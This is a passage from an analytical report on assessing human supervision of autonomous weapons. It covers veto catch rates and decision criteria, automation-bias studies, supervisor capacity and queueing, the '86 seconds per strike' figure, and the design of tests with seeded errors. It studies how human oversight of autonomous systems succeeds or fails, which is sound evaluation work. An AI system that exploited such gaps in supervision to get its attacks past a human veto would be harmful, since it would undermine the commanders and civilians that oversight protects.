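| False-veto rate | 0% | 11.5% | 5% | 14% |
| d′ | not defined | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Wrong share of attacks carried out | 10% | 10% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Correct decisions, of all 200 | 90% | 81% | 92.5% | 86% |
| Value if C is 9 | 0 | 0 | 117 | 130 |
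| Value if C is 2 | 140 | 124 | 159 | 149 |

With C at 9, the supervisor raises the value of the set of missions from zero to 117 units, while the random vetoer, with the same override rate, adds nothing. Setting a target for the override rate would not help, because a supervisor with too few vetoes could meet it by stopping a few attacks at random.

The last column shows that the supervisor could do better without becoming any more perceptive. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains for people working with automated classifiers, the best criterion depends on the payoffs. It also depends on how common errors are. With nine correct attacks for every wrong one, the best criterion in the model is:

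c = ln(9V/C) / d′

With C at 9, the best criterion is zero, and the supervisor's reluctance loses 13 units. With C at 2, the best criterion is 0.69, close to the supervisor's actual 0.56. A criterion of 0.56 would be right if C were about 2.7, meaning that a wrong attack is about 2.7 times as bad as a correct one is good. If the commander set the threshold assuming that C is 9, the commander and the supervisor are using different values of C, and probably nobody has told the supervisor what C is.

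Sometimes the best decision is never to intervene. Perry World House gives the example of the F/A-18, a fighter whose computer flies it during a catapult launch from a carrier. Manual corrections make a crash more likely, so the flight manual tells pilots to "remain out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely. Scoring those pilots by how often they overrode the computer would reward them for increasing the risk of a crash.

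### Appropriate reliance

Most researchers who study people working with AI instead use the term appropriate reliance, which means following the machine when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, so for a supervisor with a veto, its rate is 100% minus the catch rate. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and its rate is the false-veto rate.

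Relying too little on a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A supervisor can make this mistake only if they can start attacks as well as veto them, because a veto never adds an attack.

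Newer measures compare the answer a participant gives alone with the answer they give after seeing the machine's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which participants switched to the machine's answer when they were wrong at first and the machine was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they kept their own answer when they were right at first and the machine was wrong.

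Suppose the supervisor in the invented missions had recorded a judgement on each target before seeing the system's, and had doubted 16 of the 20 wrong targets and 30 of the 180 correct ones. After seeing the system's answers, the supervisor vetoes 14 of the 16 wrong targets and nine of the 30 correct ones, accepting the other 21. Relative self-reliance, the share of correct doubts the supervisor kept, is 14/16, or 0.88. Relative AI reliance, the share of mistaken doubts the supervisor dropped, is 21/30, or 0.70.

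The 0.88 is higher than the catch rate because it leaves out the four wrong targets that both the supervisor and the software misjudged. Those four attacks would still go ahead, so the catch rate should remain the main score for a weapon. The supervisor's first judgements help to explain the catch rate. Automation bias can explain only two of the six wrong attacks that the supervisor allowed, the two in which the supervisor abandoned a correct judgement. In the other four, the supervisor never recognised that the target was wrong, so a warning about trusting machines too much wouldn't have helped.

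Simpler measures can't make this distinction. The agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the machine's, is 88.5% for both the supervisor and the random vetoer. The switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements that end with the person adopting the machine's answer, is 23 out of 46, or 50%, which doesn't account for the fact that 21 of the switches were improvements. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement includes cases in which people would have given the same answer without advice.

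Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer before they saw the advice. The supervisor in the invented mission can't do this, because they learn of a target only when the system announces an attack on it. Assessors could add the extra step in a simulator, but supervisors might then do better in the test than they would at a normal console. The review lists "cognitive forcing", in which the design makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved reliance.

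In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that combined several types of data, with or without an explanation in ordinary language. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

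*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they decide. It compares software that recommends an answer with software that helps users weigh hypotheses, and reports that the second kind left users' evidence threshold about where it was without AI. This is a reason to measure c separately for each version of the display in the invented mission, since a redesign might make supervisors more reluctant to veto without changing the number of correct decisions.

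### What decision times can show

A console can easily record how long each decision takes. If the image takes two seconds to load and the supervisor approves the attack after one, the supervisor did not use the image. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal attack, with exclusions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. The group argues that operators may approve attacks without evaluating them if they don't have at least a few seconds to process what they see.

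A long decision time is limited evidence of careful judgement, because the supervisor may be thinking hard, answering the radio or not paying attention, while an expert may recognise a familiar tank at a glance. Variation in decision times is more useful. A supervisor who takes longer over half-hidden vehicles than over those in the open is at least responding to difficulty, whereas one who spends four seconds on every decision may be pressing the button by habit. Assessors still need the catch rate to find out whether the extra time helped.

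A supervisor on the loop allows an attack by doing nothing, so most decision times may not be recorded. The log of the invented missions might contain times for the 23 vetoes and none for the other 177 decisions. The force could require supervisors to press a key to acknowledge each announcement, but they could learn to press it without looking.

Without such records, claims about decision times are hard to settle. Early reports about Lavender, software that Israel used to search for suspected militants in Gaza, suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong and that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, the decision that most needed assessing was the commanders' choice of confidence threshold.

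### A nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, a preprint of an article published in 2024) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in a military task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to judge a partly obscured aircraft.

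In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then change their first answer, and did so in 23% of the rounds with advice, and more often in the harder rounds.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. In their model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overestimate what they know.

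The rise is better supported than the fall, because few participants had much background in AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that went up to about 0.9. Switching has the same weakness as an override rate, because it doesn't separate people who corrected a mistake from people the AI misled.

A bigger problem is that many participants could hardly do the task. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with no time limit, when guessing would have given 2.5. Somebody who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an extensively tested adviser. The result also suggests that a five-second window would protect nobody if the supervisor doesn't know what to look for.

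*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments with simulated decisions to kill. Participants identified targets as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random, so they had no good reason to follow it. Their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian ally than a judgement that someone was an enemy. The system in the invented mission gives only advice to attack. If the finding holds for real supervisors, such advice, when bad, may be less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire.

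### Volunteers and soldiers

A later study by Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin suggests that ordinary people identify aircraft differently from junior military personnel. In May 2025 they gave the task from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the comparison group got 52%. Horowitz and Kahn had defended their use of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to assume ordinary people would do it differently.

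To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer for themselves. After adjusting for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI, the estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0–21.3%). The cadets' lower figure is more impressive because they were probably right more often at first, and so had more correct answers to abandon.

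Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The young civilians hardly responded to the description. Switching more often for a tested adviser would be sensible in real life, but the advisers in this experiment were equally unreliable.

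The study also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This finding is doubtful because the analysis seems to include advice that agreed with the participant's first answer, although Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted it. With 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, cadets would have received about 524 pieces of AI advice. The analysis contains nearly as many trials, 516. If it does include agreeing advice, a cadet who was right, received AI advice that agreed and kept the same answer would count as averse to algorithms.

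The comparison also does not show that military training caused the difference between the groups. The civilians took part in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets knew more about AI, more of them were studying technical subjects, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and call for similar experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services. Cadets have not yet supervised a weapon in combat, so how serving supervisors behave is still largely unknown.

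Evidence from medicine suggests that experience reduces automation bias without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

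| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the beginners when the suggestion was wrong, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. They were doing their own job, on images they could study. The figures don't transfer directly to vehicles on a thermal camera, but they make it hard to assume that wrong suggestions wouldn't mislead trained soldiers.

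*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study closer to military work, tested people searching for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. At times of day when participants were alert, the software did not improve their detection or classification. When they used the software, their detection did not get worse as they grew tired, but they became more confident in their false alarms. An assessor should therefore not use a supervisor's confidence as a substitute for ground truth, especially late in a shift.

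Automation bias may also look milder in the laboratory than it would be in the field. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, while the invented system is wrong only one time in ten. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

### Whether a person improves on the machine

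Even a supervisor who resists bad advice may not be worth having if the machine does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compared performance under these three conditions using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

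On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was concentrated in tasks that required choosing between fixed options, as a supervisor does when allowing or vetoing an attack. The type of participant made no significant difference, and neither did explanations or displays of the AI's confidence.

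When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments found both patterns using the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate throughout. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

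This is awkward for military oversight, because armed forces want target-recognition software that outperforms soldiers. In the invented missions, the supervisor's first judgements were right on 166 of the 200 targets (83%) and the software was right on 90%, but together they reached 92.5%. Judging by the meta-analysis, such a gain would be unusual. *Beyond AI advice*, a later paper, helps to explain when it can happen. In its model, a person working with a more accurate AI should lean towards accepting its advice, and does better the more reliably they can tell good advice from bad.

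The experiments also covered a narrow range of teamwork. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between people and machines in advance. Those averaged a gain (g = 0.22), but with so few results it could be due to chance. In the invented mission, the software might assess the vehicle's shape, and the supervisor might be asked only about information the software lacks, such as the latest radio reports.

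A supervisor can make a weapon's decisions less accurate and still improve the outcome, because accuracy counts sparing a tank and hitting an ambulance as equal mistakes. The supervisor with a d′ of 2.2 and a criterion of zero made the correct decision 86% of the time, compared with 90% for the machine alone. But with C at 9, this supervisor raised the value of the ten missions from 0 to 130. If a wrong attack did only as much harm as a correct one did good, the missions would be worth 160 with the machine alone and about 152 with the supervisor.

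## How many systems and decisions one person can supervise

The supervisor who caught 14 of the 20 wrong attacks watched only one system and had an average of three minutes for each announcement. Armed forces hope to reduce staffing by giving each supervisor several systems. Whether the same person would still catch as many mistakes depends partly on the time left for each decision, which an assessor can calculate before any trial.

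### Fan-out

Roboticists use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can control effectively. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from a formula with two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to restore its performance to an acceptable level.

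FO = NT/IT + 1

If each robot can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 5. While one robot runs alone, the operator has time to help four others before returning to it.

This schedule works only if no two robots need help at once. As Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out, the formula also assumes that the operator is never idle while a robot needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time (WT), which covers both queues and problems the operator hasn't noticed:

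FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.4, so in practice the operator can run three robots.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction on 12 people, most of them cadets or serving officers, who each supervised four simulated armed drones. In the most automated of four versions, the computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, much as in the invented mission. Delays averaged 35 seconds when problems waited in a queue and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed them. Including these delays cut the estimated capacity by 36% in the veto version and by up to 67% in the others.

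Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, and the experiment measured delays instead of whether the vetoes were right. One version warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule, but its users became so absorbed in fixing it that they lost track of what the drones were doing.

Even without queues, the simple formula tends to overestimate how many robots one person can supervise. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood initially measured neglect time by letting simulated robots run until they got stuck. Real users stepped in sooner, because they saw trouble coming or didn't trust the robots to handle it. Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, since the user must choose which one to help and remember what it was doing. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can run by itself from how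 long its operator thinks it can, and finds that the two most common models overestimate fan-out.

Applying the formula to weapons raises another problem. A search robot that nobody attends to stops or wanders off, but an autonomous weapon with a human on the loop attacks unless the supervisor intervenes. How much one person can supervise therefore depends more on the number of attacks the systems announce than on the number of systems.

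### When announcements queue

If the supervisor in the invented mission needs 90 seconds to review an attack, reviewing one system's 20 attacks an hour takes 30 minutes. Two systems fill the whole hour. With five systems, the supervisor has 100 attacks to review each hour and at most 36 seconds for each.

Two systems may look just about manageable, but announcements don't arrive at even intervals. The supervisor can't save up the spare minutes from a quiet spell, so a backlog forms whenever several attacks come close together. Queueing theory, which Nehme and Cummings apply to operators, gives the average wait before a review begins. If s is the review time and u is the share of the supervisor's time that reviews occupy, and every review takes equally long, then:

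Average wait = s × u / [2 × (1 − u)]

The bottom of the fraction approaches zero as u approaches 100%, so the wait grows faster and faster. The last column of the table shows the effect of review times that vary widely around the same average (an exponential distribution).

| Attacks announced per hour | Time occupied | Average wait, equal reviews | Average wait, varied reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
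| 20 | 50% | 45 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| 28 | 70% | 1.8 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 32 | 80% | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 6.8 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| 40 | 100% | No limit | No limit |

Going from 20 to 36 attacks an hour adds 80% to the work but makes the average wait nine times as long. These waits are long-run averages for attacks announced at random times, and a one-hour mission would end before the worst queues had fully formed. But real announcements can come in bursts. If a column of five vehicles produced five announcements at once, the last would wait six minutes for its review to begin.

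Review times vary. In pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), which used fan-out to choose the size of a drone fleet, operators needed about 5 seconds to launch a recharged drone but 51 to replan a route. A low average workload doesn't rule out queues. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

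Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, the supervisor could review 28 attacks an hour, enough for one system but not two. Five systems would need four supervisors. One supervisor could take on two systems by cutting the average review to 63 seconds, but the force would have to check that the catch rate didn't fall.

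All of these waits assume that the system does not fire until somebody has reviewed the attack. If it instead fires 90 seconds after each announcement unless the supervisor vetoes the attack, any attack announced while the supervisor is busy goes ahead without a full review. If the supervisor finishes each review before starting another, this happens to a third of attacks with one system, half with two and 71% with five. A supervisor who catches 70% of the wrong attacks they review would therefore catch only 47%, 35% and 20% of all wrong attacks, respectively.

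The commander could order the system to cancel any attack that nobody has reviewed. This would protect more ambulances but let more tanks escape. In the value-per-hour model, the system should cancel unreviewed attacks if a wrong attack is more than nine times as bad as a correct one is good. Below that ratio, the attacks should go ahead if the law allows them. The order should specify whether unreviewed attacks are cancelled or go ahead.

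Giving a supervisor very little to do is also risky. Cummings and Mitchell note that boredom and complacency can reduce awareness of the situation, so a person who gets one announcement every half-hour might miss it.

### The 86-second figure

Dividing time by decisions can also mislead. Summers writes in War on the Rocks that a thousand strikes in 24 hours, the widely cited pace of the 2026 war with Iran, leave roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. The count comes from General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026).

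If 1,000 strikes are carried out in a day, they come 86.4 seconds apart on average. That interval shows how long each decision took only if one person or team made all the decisions that day, one after another. Each decision could have taken longer if several teams worked at the same time or if some decisions were made before that day.

If several teams work in parallel, the time available for each target is the interval multiplied by the number of teams. Twenty teams would have had 29 minutes per target, and 100 teams almost two and a half hours. Review can also start before the war. Caine spoke of months and in some cases years of planning, and of hundreds of preplanned targets. One team working eight hours a day for 30 days beforehand could have spent 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets.

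These team sizes are hypothetical, but American targeting, as published descriptions present it, involves several staffs and more than a day's notice. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* describes intelligence officers who assemble possible targets, specialists who choose munitions, and lawyers who review the targets. The resulting orders to aircraft are typically for two days ahead. Defense One (2026) divides the process into six stages, and the 86-second figure does not measure any of them.

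The interval also changes with the count and the period. Forces News' *One thousand five hundred strikes in 24 hours* gives a higher count, which would make the interval 58 seconds. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), from the command that ran the campaign, gives about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days, or one every 187 seconds. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, or one every 173 to 288 seconds. The interval became two or three times as long because the bombing slowed down, so a longer interval doesn't show that reviewers examined each target more thoroughly.

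Some targets could have received less than 86 seconds of review, because reviewers also spend time on targets they reject and may give a mobile missile launcher spotted during the fighting much less attention than a preplanned bunker. If one officer had to give final approval to every strike on the first day, that officer could have spent at most 86 seconds per target on average. Summers may therefore be right that existing review procedures were not built for this tempo, but the 86-second figure doesn't prove it.

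*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, by researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, says that the degree of human oversight in the campaign remains unclear. This fits the public evidence better than the claim, in a guest commentary for RUSI, that the tempo compressed human deliberation "to the vanishing point".

To settle the matter, investigators would need records for every target the staffs considered, including those they rejected. The records would have to show when each reviewer opened and closed the file, how much of that time they spent working on it, and how many reviewers were on duty. Investigators should separate preplanned targets from those found during the fighting and report the shortest review times as well as the average. They would also need the date of the last intelligence check, because a building that received a long review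 a year earlier may since have become a school.

The same mistake appears in other figures, which are calculated as if one person made every decision. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour as one every 3.6 seconds. If the 20 soldiers in the targeting team it describes shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The figure of under four seconds for the Air Force's goal of 1,000 targets an hour needs the same correction.

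A more useful approach is to calculate how many people the force needs from the time a proper review takes. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people then validate. If each check took 90 seconds, 12,000 would take 300 hours. An analyst who worked a 40-hour week and was busy 70% of the time would do 28 hours of checks, so the unit would need 11 analysts. If it had only three, an evaluator could conclude without seeing its logs that most of the checks were hurried or missing.

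### Measuring workload and awareness

Time occupied is a crude measure of workload, because 90 seconds spent on a tank in the open are less tiring than 90 seconds spent on a shape in smoke. The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. In the full version, they also compare the six scales in pairs to determine how much each counts towards a total score out of 100.

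The index is cheap and easy to use, but it depends on the supervisor's memory and honesty. A supervisor who had 50 quiet minutes and 10 frantic ones may give the hour a moderate rating, even though the mistakes probably came in those 10 minutes. Soldiers may also give a low rating if they think a high one will make them look weak.

Researchers can measure spare capacity by adding a second task. In *Plan or not* (2014), people directed a remote rescue robot while solving puzzles. Fan-out, the inverse of the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, was 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not. The robot therefore took up 43% of the participant's time with planning and 60% without it. Second tasks are useful in a laboratory, but they add to the workload they are meant to measure, and a conscientious supervisor may ignore the second task.

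Situation awareness means perceiving what is there, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. Mica Endsley's freeze-and-question method tests all three. The experimenter stops the simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks questions. In the invented mission, the experimenter could ask where the nearest friendly troops are, why the system chose its current target, and which vehicle it will probably attack next. The answers can be scored objectively against the simulator's record.

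Researchers cannot freeze a real battle to question the supervisor. Questions asked during a freeze also test memory, and a good supervisor may not memorise something that is always visible on the screen. After the first freeze, people may start watching for whatever the experimenter asked about. Some researchers ask questions while the task continues and time the answers, which avoids the freeze but gives the supervisor one more thing to do.

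Measuring physiological signals, such as heart rate, pupil size and electrical activity in the brain, doesn't interrupt the supervisor and can show short peaks in workload that a questionnaire misses. But the signals also respond to many things besides workload. Pupils widen in the dark, and hearts beat faster in heat or fear, both of which are common in war. The signals also differ between people, so assessors have to calibrate them for each supervisor. Even then, a normal heart rate doesn't show that the supervisor has noticed something important, such as an ambulance.

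An assessor who wants to know how many attacks are too many should increase the load in steps and see when decisions get worse. Olsen and Wood similarly looked for the point at which adding robots stopped improving results. They found it at about eight robots, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), though that paper's own experiments found no such limit for some tasks. This approach takes many runs because people and missions differ.

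### Trials with swarms and uncrewed aircraft

DARPA's OFFSET programme, which ended in 2021, tried to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for fighting in cities. Raytheon BBN, one of the contractors, reported that one person controlled 130 real and 30 simulated robots in the final exercise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) says earlier work had suggested a limit of eight to twelve. It also explains that software can raise the limit by letting a person give a single command to a whole group. This takes much less time per robot than instructing each one separately, where the work grows in proportion to the number of robots.

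Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker used body sensors, among other measures, to estimate the workload of the Raytheon team's swarm commander in that exercise. The estimate frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. This is good evidence that one expert can direct more than 100 robots, but not that the same person could review their attacks. If each of the 130 real robots announced one attack an hour, reviewing one hour's attacks at 90 seconds each would take three and a quarter hours.

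People may need to check even very independent robots. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge that had a single supervisor who could communicate with the robots searching a tunnel. The designers had planned for very little human involvement, but in the first field deployment the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or locations. The team later added ways to take control of a robot.

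Tests with combat aircraft have given each person far fewer systems to control. In 2025 the Air Force Research Laboratory reported that the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in a training scenario over Florida. In June that year, Boeing announced that an operator aboard an Australian E-7A radar aircraft had controlled two real MQ-28 drones and one simulated one. In October an F-22 pilot directed a single MQ-20 over Nevada from a tablet in the cockpit. In their announcements, the companies and the laboratory presented these flights mainly as proof that the aircraft could work together and gave no workload scores or counts of mistaken decisions.

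It makes sense for a pilot who also has to fly to supervise only a few drones. If each drone ran alone for 120 seconds and then needed 30 seconds of help, a pilot who could spare only a third of their attention would have 50 seconds in each 150-second cycle, enough to help one drone but not two. A radar aircraft has other crew members to fly it, so its drone operator could probably supervise more.

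Drone swarms in Ukraine have also been small. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal described a unit that used software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, typically to coordinate one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The software reduced the number of people needed for the mission from nine to three (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator), which was still as many people as drones.

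## Designing a test of oversight

The published accounts of those swarms and drone flights don't show whether the people in charge would have caught a mistake, because nobody reported planting one. A test of oversight includes planted mistakes. Testers choose which decisions to test, who will make them, the conditions to compare, the scenarios, the mistakes to plant, the number of trials and the pass mark. They should write all of this down before the first run, because somebody who can choose the measure after seeing the results will usually find one on which the weapon did well.

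### The decisions and the people

An hour of the invented mission gives the supervisor about 20 chances to veto an attack, but it gives the commander only one order to write and usually no reason to terminate the mission. Testers need at least 20 missions to observe 20 decisions about termination, and some of those missions must go badly enough to justify it. Vetoes take less time to test, so the numbers below are for vetoes. All the supervisors should work under the same order, because otherwise some could score higher just for having a better-drawn area.

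The supervisors should resemble the people who will do the job in a war, including reservists and replacements who have taken only the shortest course. Unusually weak operators distort a comparison as much as unusually strong ones. In the DASH experiments, for example, the software beat planners working on unfamiliar problems under deliberate time pressure.

Testers also need enough supervisors. One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so testers learn less about supervisors in general from 20 decisions by one supervisor than from one decision by each of 20. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are. If ρ is 0.1, 200 planted errors split evenly among ten supervisors provide about as much information as 69 independent decisions. Split among 20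 supervisors, they provide about as much as 105.

### Machine alone, people alone, and both

Suppose the ten invented missions end with 171 correct attacks and six wrong ones. That result could come from a good supervisor or from a machine that needed no supervisor. To find out which, testers have to run the same scenarios in three ways. In the first, the machine works alone and every attack it announces goes ahead. In the second, people work without the machine, watching the same camera feeds for the same hour and choosing the targets themselves. In the third, the machine announces its attacks and the supervisor can veto them.

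The comparison is fairer with a fourth condition, in which the commander raises the confidence threshold until the system drops its 23 least certain attacks, the same number the supervisor vetoed. The table's figure of 12 wrong attacks among those 23 is an assumption, as is its result for people alone.

| Condition | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Value if C is 9 | Value if C is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
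| Machine alone | 180 | 20 | 0 | 140 |
| Machine alone, higher threshold | 169 | 8 | 97 | 153 |
| People alone | 120 | 5 | 75 | 110 |
| Machine and supervisor | 171 | 6 | 117 | 159 |

With C at 9, the supervisor adds 117 units to the mission as ordered, but only 20 to one with a better threshold. Without the second row, the supervisor would get credit for fixing a poor setting. If people alone had scored above 117, the supervisor would still have improved on the machine, but the force would have done better without the machine.

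Nobody should judge the same scenario twice, because people remember details such as where an ambulance was. Testers can assign people to conditions randomly, or give each person different scenarios in each condition and rotate which scenarios go with which condition. Vetoes also change the rest of the mission. A tank that the supervisor spares may drive away or reappear ten minutes later, so two supervisors' missions soon stop being comparable. Testers can still measure the catch rate by replaying one recorded set of announcements to everybody, but they have to let each simulation continue and count the outcomes to measure the value of the mission.

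### Making the scenarios realistic

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces. Testers can run very few of them. A sensible set of test scenarios starts with ordinary missions, in roughly the proportions the force expects, then adds the conditions most likely to make human oversight fail.

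Testers can easily include fatigue by running sessions at the end of a night's duty. To test lost links, they should cut the connection when the supervisor doesn't expect it. Attacks during the cut should count in the mission's result but not in the supervisor's catch rate, because nobody can veto them. Once the link returns, testers should also measure how long the supervisor takes to work out what the system has been doing.

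Testing oversight against deception requires people who play the enemy and are free to try what a real enemy might. In Millennium Challenge, a large American war game in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next, and he gave up his command in protest. They had a reason to restart, since thousands of participants still had training to complete, but the first result should stay on the record after a restart.

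The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has useful rules for testing a system in conditions outside its training data. It calls for an independent test dataset that shares no items with the development data and includes unfamiliar kinds of example. Testers must withhold this dataset from the developers and evaluate how well users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour by the system. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it would not cover a weapon that had learned its tactics through reinforcement learning.

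These four stresses, each present or absent, give 16 combinations. The manual mentions combinatorial testing, which can reduce the number of runs. Five well-chosen runs can cover every present-or-absent combination of any two stresses, such as a tired supervisor with a good link and a tired supervisor with a broken one. They may expose a failure that occurs only when two stresses are combined, but they are too few to measure how much each stress matters.

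### Planting the errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that testers place in the system's output to see whether the supervisor catches it. The best ones are mistakes the system made in earlier tests, because people who invent mistakes tend to invent obvious ones. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends automated searches for conditions in which a model's output changes rapidly, and testers would do well to look for more mistakes under those conditions.

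The mix of errors in a test can change a supervisor's score. Suppose a supervisor catches 95% of the errors involving tractors and 45% of those involving ambulances. The overall catch rate is 70% if the test has equal numbers of each, 85% if four in five errors involve tractors, and 55% if four in five involve ambulances. Testers should match the mix to the errors the system makes in the field and report the catch rate for each type separately.

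Some correct attacks should look suspicious too, such as one on a tank under branches, because otherwise a supervisor can do well by vetoing anything odd. Seeded errors must also not be recognizable by clues such as a sharper image or a regular interval. Before the test, people who know that it contains seeded errors can try to pick them out by such clues alone. If they do better than chance, the testers still have clues to remove.

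### How many errors, and what pass mark

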